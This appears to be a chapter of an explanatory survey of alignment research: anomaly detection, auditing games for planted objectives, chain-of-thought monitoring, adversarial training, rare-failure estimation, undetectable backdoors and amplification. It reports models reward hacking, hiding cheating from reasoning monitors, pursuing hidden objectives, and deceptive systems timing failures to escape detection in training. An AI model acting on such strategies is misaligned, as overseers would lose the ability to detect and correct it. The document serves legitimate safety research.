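In the Alignment Research Center's next approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), researchers study the predictor's calculations instead of asking the system questions. They start with a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and look for an explanation of how the calculations produce that appearance. The explanation might be that the cameras receive light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. They then test whether the same explanation accounts for a new prediction.

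If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but the usual explanation for this no longer holds because the arrangement of atoms changed. Even a replica perfect to the last atom would fail the test. A stable object normally looks the same because small disturbances don't alter it, but here someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave no trace. Detecting the theft requires knowing that the usual explanation no longer applies, but not how the theft worked.

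The method could also expose a system that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and badly afterwards, because a different mechanism would then produce its answers. But the method depends on having a collection of cases that people know to be clean. In the case of the cube solver, the agent may have put a signal into every program it ever wrote, so sending a signal would look normal and the method would detect nothing.

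ARC proposed a simple test for such methods. Someone trains a network to misbehave on particular inputs, and researchers have to recognise those inputs when they arrive. ARC considers this much easier than examining a network in advance, without seeing the inputs that make it misbehave. That harder task is part of the search for rare triggers, and checking the actions a network takes cannot replace that search.

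The main obstacle has been defining an explanation and then finding one. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center accepts that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would have to use it. By 2026 the center's plan, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, was to flag deception and reward hacking inside a model during training, and to train against the flags. The practical work was still a long way from that. In a contest the center launched, entrants try to improve its estimates for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple, untrained networks.

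Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make the researchers' work obsolete. He is fairly confident that every network's behaviour has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. He recommends the work as a backup because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods fail before AI systems broadly surpass people.

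### Audits for a planted objective

Other researchers test what auditors can already find, using models in which they have deliberately planted hidden aims. The auditors investigate the model's aims instead of judging a single action. Because the researchers know which aim they planted, they can check the auditors' findings against a known answer, which they would not have in ordinary use.

In 2025 a group led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model first learned about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then learned to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had picked up something like a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.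 They used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and tools that pick out meaningful patterns in a network's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for informed oversight, because the auditors had no list that contained the answer. But the game tested only one model with one objective, and the training documents described the errors that the model exploited. A goal that arose by accident during reinforcement learning might leave no such documents. An auditing game also has something to find, while auditors of a real product may find nothing and have to decide when to stop looking.

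Researchers have since widened the range of test models. Anthropic published an open replication of the auditing game's model and, in November 2025, a comparison of ways to detect lies across a varied set of dishonest models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, described in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of October 2025*, trained three families of models to keep a secret and had an auditing agent try to extract it. In one family, the models answer as if they know that the user is a woman but deny knowing it when asked. This is a small working example of latent knowledge, which a model uses but won't report.

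The planted secrets are simple facts that people already have words for. An auditor can guess "the user is a woman" and check the guess. These tests don't include the mismatch that worries ARC, where the system's knowledge doesn't correspond to any human concept, so success in them is little evidence that an auditor could handle that mismatch.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and another AI system can monitor that reasoning while they work. This gives the overseer some of the information that informed oversight requires, with very little extra effort. If an agent plans a transmitter in writing, the monitor doesn't have to discover it from the finished program.

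The monitor may not need to be more capable than the model it monitors. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could detect when a stronger reasoning model cheated on coding tasks, and that it did so far better by reading the model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions. The reasoning often included explicit plans to get round the tests.

Artur Zolkowski, Wen Xing and colleagues tested how far such monitoring can be trusted, using toy tasks and more realistic simulations. Monitoring was accurate and efficient when nothing encouraged the models to hide their reasoning, but under strong pressure to hide it, some models completed harmful tasks undetected. Models concealed less in their internal reasoning than in reasoning they were prompted to include in the answer. Zolkowski and colleagues conclude that developers need to test each model separately before relying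 on a monitor.

These models were instructed to conceal, but training can also lead a model to conceal without anyone asking for it. The OpenAI researchers reduced an agent's reward whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A little of this training improved behaviour. With more of it, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, so the monitor could no longer catch them.

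The split training signal has the same problem. Written reasoning is an explanation, and once it affects the score, the agent can raise its score either by behaving better or by explaining less. Gradient descent leads to whichever is easier to reach. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues more generally that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks the evidence of recent years has made this look more likely.

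The OpenAI researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. A developer who follows this advice can still use the monitor to find faulty tests that an agent is exploiting, and then repair them, as the MiMo team did with the leaks its hack agent found. This is slower than penalising the reasoning, and the developer has to tolerate some misbehaviour that the monitor has already found, but the monitor remains a fairly independent measurement.

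Keeping the monitor out of the reward doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays readable. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. If two models each misbehave 100 times, but the reasoning reveals this in 80 cases for the first and 40 for the second, the second appears to misbehave half as often. To correct for this, a developer has to estimate how often misbehaviour shows up in the reasoning, which requires cases where the misbehaviour is known from another source, such as a planted opportunity to cheat.

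## Finding the situations in which a system would fail worst

Even an overseer who judges every action correctly sees only the actions that come up in training. The overseer can't penalise a failure that is too rare to occur there, but it may happen many times once the system handles far more inputs.

In a blog post of 1 February 2018, Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because a single failure might quickly do irreversible damage. He wanted a worst-case guarantee that the system never fails catastrophically on any input. In practice, developers would look for a model that never gives an output its overseer would judge catastrophic. A later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because it assumes that developers can't safely test how a system behaves when it has a real chance to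 cause a catastrophe.

Christiano discussed three techniques: adversarial training, verification and transparency. DeepMind (2019) gave a similar list for machine learning in general: adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification.

### Malign and benign failures

Christiano asks for a guarantee only against malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. For example, an agent might write a working cube solver but include a hidden transmitter whenever the user is a bank. In a benign failure, the system meets something it can't handle and performs badly, as when the user chooses an obscure programming language and the agent writes a broken solver.

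Benign failures can do great harm when the stakes are high, and attackers can exploit them like any other security hole. But unlike malign failures, they don't consistently advance some other goal at the expense of what people want. Christiano also thinks that nobody can eliminate incompetence on every possible input, but that malign failures seem less likely and might be avoidable even in the worst case.

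Christiano admitted that the boundary between incompetence and working against a person is blurred. A system that slightly mispredicts what a person wants is merely incompetent, but a powerful search will exploit the error and so work against the person. He hoped the boundary would be sharper in systems that aim to accept correction rather than to find the best outcome, but called this hope highly speculative.

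The plan also needs an overseer that is considerably smarter than the model in training and can recognise a malign output. Christiano hoped amplification and informed oversight would provide such an overseer.

### Adversarial training

Developers can train an adversary to search for inputs on which the model fails catastrophically. They then retrain the model on the failures the adversary finds and repeat the search.

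The main difficulty is that the adversary may stop finding failures while many remain. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure is found 2ᴺ seconds after the search begins. The 24th would then take 194 days and the 25th 388, so a year of searching would find 24 failures. Doubling the effort would find one more. If the situations that the model meets in use amount to a search a million times as large, they will trigger 44 failures, 20 of which the developers will have missed.

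Christiano therefore looks for ways to make the adversary's job easier. Developers could amplify the adversary or give it tools for reading the model's internals. They could count an attempt as successful if the adversary gets the model to reason in a way that would be dangerous in other circumstances, even if the output is harmless. They could also let the adversary change some of the model's internal calculations, so it wouldn't have to fake a rare situation convincingly. However, an adversary with too much control can make any model fail, so developers would have to limit it to failures that could arise naturally.

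In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the adversary has to find every way the model could fail, because any one of them could cause a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that it would be very hard for developers to know it had. Christiano didn't reply to this point, and his own example supports it. When a search finds nothing new, there may be no failures left, or the next one may take twice as long to find.

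### Verification

Verification tries to settle the question with a certificate, a proof that no input makes the system behave badly. A tiny network shows how a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. It takes two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

f(x, y) = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

Neither difference can exceed 1, so f can't exceed 2. If outputs above 3 would be catastrophic, this argument rules them out without any testing. But the bound is loose because x − y and y − x can't both equal 1. The true maximum of f is 1. If outputs above 1.5 were catastrophic, the network would still be safe, but this argument wouldn't prove it.

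Christiano relates such proofs to adversarial training. The most obvious certificate lists every input and shows that the model does well on each, but for 100-bit inputs the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The proof about f is short because it lets an imaginary adversary set both differences to 1 at once, which a real adversary can't do. If the imaginary adversary can't push the output above 3, no real input can.

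Proofs about large networks are extremely hard. Christiano thought they might still be possible if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and tried to prove only an undemanding property that the model satisfies by a wide margin, just as f stays well below 3.

Developers also need a specification, an exact statement of what they want to prove. "The output is below 3" is a specification, but nobody can write one for "never does anything catastrophic", just as nobody can list every unwanted extra. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer instead. If M is the fast model and O(x, y) is the slow model's verdict on output y for input x, the developers try to prove that

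for every x, O(x, M(x)) = acceptable.

O is needed only before M is in use, so O can be far too slow for everyday work. Verification would then transfer the reliability of the slow model, O, to the fast one, M.

Developers still need to build a trustworthy O. If the overseer is a group made by amplification, a trusted model of one member gives a trusted model of the whole group, and developers can repeat the process in each round. The first round needs a starting point, perhaps a weak model that answers only a narrow range of questions. Christiano also considered turning a catastrophe-checker into a looser test for an adversary with extra freedom, like the one in the proof about f. He found none of his ideas about specification satisfactory on its own.

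To Shah, the missing specification seemed to rule out verification unless developers combined it with other methods. Using a model of the overseer seemed possible in theory but likely to take a great deal of computation, because most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification. Christiano replied that if O is somewhat slower than M, verification should need only somewhat more computation. Shah accepted this but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would require orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the gap would grow as the environment became more complex.

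Christiano wasn't sure that this was true in general. If even a random model has the property, while the task itself needs almost all of the model's capacity, verification might add little overhead. Shah agreed that his own point was not a clear obstruction. The exchange gives another reason to leave benign failures out of the guarantee, since a random network is incompetent but very unlikely to carry out a harmful plan.

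### Transparency

Developers can also study a model's internal calculations during training. Christiano is more hopeful about finding malign failures this way than benign ones, because a malign failure requires intelligence. Gradient descent makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training inputs, so a part that is never or very rarely active in training can't become intelligent. The part that carries out a malign failure must therefore also run during training, while behaving well. Researchers could look for it by studying the model on ordinary training data, without first guessing the rare input that would trigger it.

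He gives the example of aliens who simulate human evolution to obtain a mathematician. The aliens take some humans out of the simulation and train them to solve alien problems, and over several generations they remove anyone who refuses. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that the remaining humans will always cooperate. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

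Shah first read the argument as assuming that AI systems don't generalise well beyond their training data, an assumption he wasn't confident in, especially for general intelligence. Christiano said he didn't mean to assume this. He explained that the intelligent parts of a model must do something on the training data, since that is how they became intelligent, but they may work just as well elsewhere. Shah said this made sense. He had also objected that transparency probably can't provide a guarantee, because researchers can't be sure that their tools reveal every possible failure in a form they understand. Christiano didn't answer that objection in the thread.

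The argument helps researchers find the abilities behind a malign failure, but the trigger may be much harder to notice. A system could use the same planning ability to write every honest program in training and to add a transmitter, depending only on a check of the date. Researchers would see the planning constantly, but the check is small and its result would never have changed. If they did find it, Christiano would be wary of training it away, because further training might leave only the failures that nobody can interpret.

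### Describing a situation instead of producing it

An adversary may know what kind of input would make a model fail and still be unable to produce it. For example, a Y-optimiser could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The system can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, but the adversary would have to factor the number to create such an input. If somebody eventually publishes the factors, the system might come across them long after training has ended.

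Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, develops a proposal by Christiano for such cases. The adversary only describes a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer judges how the model would behave on them. Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. He requires only that the model behave acceptably, so it may make honest mistakes or do nothing useful.

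Some descriptions would be unfair to any model, such as "an input that would make the model kill everyone". To deal with these, Hubinger weights each description α by how likely it is to apply when the model is in use:

P(α applies) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α).

The penalty is the highest value over all descriptions. If the overseer thinks the factors have a 20% chance of occurring, and that the model is 90% likely to misbehave if they do, this description's value is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. For a safe model, the unfair description would make misbehaviour certain if it applied, but it has almost no chance of applying, so its value is close to zero.

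This moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer that estimates the probabilities. The overseer can't run the model on factors nobody has, so it has to infer what the model would do from its internals. It should be uncertain by default and approve a model only if the model is transparent enough to show that it would behave acceptably. Hubinger thinks the hardest condition is that a capable model of this kind must exist and training must be able to find it without too many extra resources. Without suitable transparency methods, he thinks his approach is unlikely to work.

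The overseer is an amplified version of the model it oversees, so it might be untrustworthy for the same reasons. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developers already trust, and checking often enough that the model never becomes able to deceive the overseer between checks.

A model might instead fail at random, with no particular trigger. Suppose it behaves acceptably on n training steps and then takes m steps in use, with the same unknown chance of failure at every step. If all values of that chance were equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

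m ÷ (n + m + 1).

After a million training steps without a failure, the formula gives the chance of at least one failure as about 1% over the next 10,000 steps, 50% over the next million and 99.9% over the next billion. Hubinger considers the starting assumption conservative, since developers may have reason to expect random failures to be rare. But the formula also requires conditions in use to be like those in training.

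A deceptive system that couldn't distinguish training from use might choose how often to fail. If both periods are equally long, the failure rate that maximizes the chance that its first failure happens in use gives it a 50% chance of getting through training without failing. If it gets through training, it has a 50% chance of failing in use.

### Redwood Research's test

Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a small task meant to resemble the larger problem (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model continued a story by one sentence. The researchers treated any new injury to a character as a catastrophe and trained a classifier to reject sentences that contained one. No formula defines an injury in a story, so people had to judge the examples, as they would with a real catastrophe.

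People attacked the classifier by writing passages with injuries that it missed. They could see its score, so they could tell whether they were getting closer. The team also had GPT-3 rewrite existing examples, and built a tool that helped attackers find useful wording changes. The team then trained the classifier on the failures.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
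| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Failure rate on ordinary stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |

The times without the tool come from the paper's November 2022 revision. The conference abstract says the time without the tool tripled. The improvement on ordinary stories is uncertain because failures were so rare.

In Christiano's illustration, an attacker who doubles the search time gets only one failure further. Ziegler, who had hoped for much higher reliability, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team had trained a fairly small classifier on about 4,900 examples from the tool, and expected larger models to learn more from each one. Still, later classifiers resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier ones, even though most attacks designed for later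 classifiers also worked on earlier ones. Training therefore seems to have fixed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The attack times and the failure rate measure different risks. Ziegler compares them to two strategies a deceptive system could use: waiting for a clear sign that training is over, or failing at random, too rarely for anyone to notice in training. Searching for a failure is also far cheaper than waiting for a random one. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier would cost about $10,000 by labelling ordinary examples and about $8 by having an attacker use the tool.

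### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Developers who can't find a failure may still be able to estimate how likely it is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs from simple rules and estimated how often a model would output a particular token (a word or part of a word) next.

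They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to measure the true frequency of each output token, and selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the normal probability of input x, the estimate is the average of

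p(x)/q(x) for inputs that cause the event, and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the event happens only when two unusual words both appear, and each appears independently with a probability of one in 1,000. If q raises each probability to one half, a quarter of the sampled inputs cause the event. Each of these has a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.5)², or four millionths, so the average over all samples is one in a million, the correct probability.

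Unlike importance sampling, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation doesn't need to find inputs that cause the event. Its best-performing version records the model's internal state just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,536 runs. Suppose the event requires unusual values in both parts, each of which occurs once in 1,000 runs. About 66 runs will have an unusual first part and about 66 will have an unusual second part, but probably no run will have both. About 4,300 of the artificial states will have both, which gives an estimated probability of one in a million.

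Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Developers could use either method to train a model to lower its estimated chance of failure. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, since it depends on inputs that the search has already found. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it needs no such inputs, so training with it might also reduce failures that no search can find.

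It can be easy to estimate the probability of an output even when nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits, the probability of a chosen code can be estimated by treating the output as random. This approach can fail because the parts of a model's calculations may not be independent. A model that checks for a trigger might connect parts that seem unrelated on ordinary inputs, which would make the estimate wrong in the case that matters.

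*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports practical problems with both importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling often found no suitable inputs for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't know in practice. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability of rare events because its two parts were not independent.

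Their own method divides a rare event into more likely stages. For example, a chance of one in 100 million could be split into eight stages, each with a chance of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states that come closest to the event and generates variations of them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. Activation extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because its errors were usually overestimates. These tests used tiny models and single tokens, whereas a harmful plan would take many steps.

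### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger models, mainly versions of Anthropic's Claude. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. This is informative even when the model refuses every time, since a query with a chance of one in 1,000 is closer to producing the behaviour than one with a chance of one in a million.

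They then forecast the highest p among a much larger number of queries. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating ψ to the logarithm of the number of queries. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p, which means taking the square root of p.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
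|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failure, but could still forecast a serious risk at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

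The forecasts also helped direct an automated search for failures. With a fixed budget, the searcher could use many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better one. The forecasts identified the more successful option 63% of the time, against 54% for always picking the one that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Automated search can find failures too rare to matter in use, or miss common ones by trying the wrong kind of attack.

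These forecasts assume that the test queries resemble those in actual use, and they also need near misses. A model that can sometimes be persuaded to give dangerous information will usually respond to some wordings more than others, so its weaker failures help predict the stronger ones. But a model that fails only when given the factors of RSA-2048 might have practically zero probability of failing on every test query, which would leave no trend to extrapolate.

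### Limits on finding planted triggers

Cryptography can hide a trigger from any practical search. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key, and only that holder can produce a valid one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use signatures to plant a trigger in any model. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which its output differs from the original's.

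For certain training methods, they also show how to hide a trigger from someone who can inspect the model's parameters and training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

They rule out an efficient test that would detect every trigger in every model. They don't show that gradient descent would create such a trigger by itself, and Christiano's transparency argument might still help with models that nobody has tampered with. But a developer who uses a model that somebody else trained can't rely on that argument.

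Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, return to the easier problem of recognising a trigger when it arrives. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with f*, which gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
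4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which it is.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose it too, the two cases could look identical to the defender.

When computing power is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d of the class of functions the attacker can use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

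The defender wins by learning how the function normally behaves. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000. From 999 random examples, the defender can predict the function's answer to a new input with an error rate of at most 1%. The chance that any of those examples comes from the small region where f* differs from f is also about 1%. If the prediction differs from the function's answer, the input is probably a trigger. The defender can repeat this with new examples and take a majority vote.

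Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues find that such defenders have an efficient defence for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for reasonably sized circuits in general, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to conceal the change. For small decision trees, defence can be easier than learning, since checking one for a trigger takes no longer than running it once if all inputs are equally likely. Nobody has shown whether networks trained by gradient descent are more like these trees or more like scrambled circuits.

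The rules of the game also affect the result. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) fixes the distribution in advance but lets the attacker choose specific inputs. It uses cryptography to construct a task for which no defence works.

The cryptographic limit may not apply when an attacker can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

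Results from experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. The attack and the defence both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and neither did better than chance when learning the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

The defender in Kaneko's argument already has examples of inputs that set off the trigger, perhaps from earlier attacks or incidents. A developer who wants to prevent the first incident still has to find those inputs, which is the original problem. The argument also doesn't cover a Y-optimiser that chooses its own signal, such as the factors of RSA-2048, because it wouldn't have learned the rule from labels in its training data.

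## Whether detection and worst-case search are enough together

Detection and worst-case search each depend on the other. Suppose an agent hides a phone signal in one cube solver in ten million, and its overseer recognises the signal every time it sees one. If developers review 100,000 random programs, the chance that they meet even one signal is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000 ≈ 1%.

If users then request a billion programs, about 100 of them will transmit. A search for rare failures could lead the overseer to the inputs that produce these programs. But the programs also solve the cube, so an adversary that finds such an input will conclude that nothing went wrong unless something recognises the signal.

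Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research explains the dependence in his interview with Filan. A system trained with a perfect reward signal could still behave well during training and fail afterwards. If the signal is poor, a system can fool its overseers throughout training while pursuing another goal. Careful oversight may also be too expensive to apply to every action once the system is in use, so the system has to be reliable without it.

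Filan suggested that a system could steer the world into a situation that never came up in training and misbehave there, a failure that an adversary might never look for. Ziegler replied that the steering is already unacceptable, and that the overseer should detect and stop it.

Developers could rely on the overseer alone by adding its verdict to the ordinary training score, as Hubinger considers in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. This approach guarantees acceptable behaviour only on average, and only if conditions in use match those in training.

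### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) divides the alignment problem in a way that roughly matches his two remedies. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. For this to hold, AI systems must be unable to corrupt their training or seize resources before developers can collect new data and retrain them. In such situations, developers need only good average performance on the decisions that actually come up. The rest of the problem is handling catastrophes, and Christiano said he didn't quite know how to formulate it.

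He did give a formal version of the low-stakes half. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves as intended at every later step. Let ρ be the most that one output can change this utility, and let k be the number of steps before developers can retrain on what happened. Over T steps, the total loss compared with a system that always behaved as intended should be at most some constant times

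ρ × k × √T.

If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the loss is at most 100 over 10,000 steps, or an average of 0.01 per step. Over a million steps it is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per step. But if a single decision could destroy everything people value, ρ is so large that the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, because U[t] already assumes good behaviour afterwards. Developers can therefore train on one decision at a time, if they can score it correctly. Gradient descent provably achieves a bound of this form when the loss function is convex. Christiano has only an informal argument that something similar should hold for neural networks.

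Detection is still necessary when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand those steps, things could still gradually go badly wrong. He chose to work on the low-stakes half of the problem first partly because he expected a good training objective to resemble the specification that adversarial training and verification need. He also thought both halves probably require "knowing what the model knows".

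Ziegler and colleagues used the same division in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, where the injury classifier stood in for a high-stakes system. A reader of Christiano's essay later argued that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes half solved. This is plausible for tasks whose results people can check, but the low-stakes half also includes eliciting latent knowledge, which remains unsolved.

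Developers can also lower the stakes. Cutting off an agent's internet access, as OpenAI did in training, reduces ρ because the agent can do less damage with one decision. Retraining more often reduces k. Neither measure helps once a bank's password has leaked through a hidden signal.

### How the induction works

Christiano hopes to keep the overseer ahead of the agent in training by induction, building each overseer from an agent that developers already trust:

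1. Developers start with an agent that is weak enough to trust.
2. They amplify it into a more capable group.
3. The group oversees the training of a new agent, which is more capable than the old one but less capable than the group. It judges the new agent's actions and searches for situations in which it would fail badly.
4. If the new agent passes, developers build the next group from copies of it and repeat the process.

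Christiano expects the gap at each step to stay small, because developers will have a trusted system with an IQ of 199 before they try to build one with an IQ of 200.

However, small risks accumulate over many rounds. If each round has an independent 1% chance of letting a harmful agent through, the chance of at least one getting through in 20 rounds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Later rounds might not correct the mistake, because the harmful agent becomes part of the next overseer.

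One commenter found a gap in the induction. The overseer is also a trained system, and training gives it only good average performance. It might check almost every possible agent correctly and still fail on the one developers are training. Christiano answered that about half of the overseer's own training would consist of repeatedly checking the current agent, so an overseer that failed at this would have a poor average. The commenter then asked whether being right at most steps is enough. If the overseer is right at 99% of steps and there are more than 100, a harmful agent might still get through.

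### Whether the first agent is safe

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objects that any agent able to start this process is already dangerous. The agent has to imitate people well enough to be intelligent, and to stay well-meaning when developers assemble its copies into a strange bureaucracy. He argues that even an agent imitating only people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day must be able to reason about systems roughly as complex as those people. He expects such an agent to be capable of doing things without its developers noticing. They would need a way to get faithful imitations from an untrusted system, and he asks why, if they had one, they couldn't use it to align a powerful AGI directly.

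A weaker agent would be safer, but Yudkowsky doubts that it would be useful. He isn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano was willing to start with a much less capable agent. In an earlier discussion he had said it could resemble the AI systems of the time, and challenged sceptics to name what such systems couldn't do. He has given a probability of more than one in three that alignment methods will keep working as AI systems grow, without much extra effort at each stage. He understood Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they won't.

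By 2026, language models that were not superintelligent were doing useful work as monitors and research assistants, which supports Christiano's view that the process can start with limited systems. But models of the same generation broke into Hugging Face and deceived volunteers on the internet, so developers can't assume a model is trustworthy just because it is weaker than the systems they hope to build next.

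### Whether a group of safe agents is safe

Yudkowsky points out that the honest members of a bureaucracy can carry out a harmful computation that none of them understands. This holds even if they are allowed to depart from the rules, because they can't steer the result by writing different symbols if they don't know what the symbols do.

The group might also run a search for the answers its members approve of most. Yudkowsky expects a search much smarter than the members to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano's plan requires the group to become more capable without any harmful optimisation. He thought that whether this is possible depends on how well people can divide up intellectual work.

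In the comments, one reader thought that large teams of scientists working for a week each could plausibly make any kind of intellectual progress safely, but doubted that scientists with ten minutes each could. If it takes a day to learn what earlier scientists found, someone with a week has six days left for new work, while someone with ten minutes never catches up. The reader called the members of such a team "human transistors", since none of them would understand the whole.

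Christiano answered that a group can divide up knowledge as well as work. Each member could keep track of a different condition that a theory has to satisfy. For problems that seem to need a flash of insight that nobody can break into steps, the group could generate many possible solutions and test each one. If a theory predicts well but nobody understands it, the group could check whether it contains a harmful optimiser. Christiano thinks this check requires only the kinds of search that the optimiser itself performs, so the group should not need a harder search.

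This makes the group's safety depend on detection. A large search will find solutions that exploit any weakness in the test, so the group needs a test that can withstand them. Christiano acknowledged this and considered it an open question whether a group could divide up the testing securely.

Reading the internals of a single agent may not be enough to detect harmful behaviour by a group. In a discussion in December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture agreed in principle that a network with even a simple notepad can do kinds of thinking that don't take place inside the network. The whole system could set out to disempower people even if nothing inside the network represented that plan. Agents already share information in this way. For example, AISI's test agents used files that earlier agents had left online.

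Anthropic has since compared teams of AI agents with individual agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that groups don't automatically inherit good behaviour from their members. Christiano wants to build a special kind of group that does inherit it, and the finding makes such a group look harder to build but doesn't rule it out.

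### How much the checks can cost

Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown is almost hopeless, while Yudkowsky suggested a slightly looser limit of about 20 to 1. If a scheme were too slow, less careful developers would build powerful systems first.

A simple calculation shows how restrictive a tenfold limit is. Suppose the overseer uses m times as much computation to judge an action as the agent used to produce it, and judges a fraction f of all actions. Training then costs

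1 + m × f

times as much as it would without oversight. If m is 1,000, judging one action in 1,000 doubles the cost, and judging one in 100 makes it 11 times as high. To stay below a tenfold slowdown, the overseer has to skip more than 99% of actions, which increases the need for a search that finds the important ones. That search uses computation too.

Christiano wants the resources needed to make AI safe to stay small compared with those needed to make it more capable. He compares this to writing an encryption program. Getting the program right takes a lot of work, but users can then defend against faster computers by choosing longer keys, without redesigning the program.

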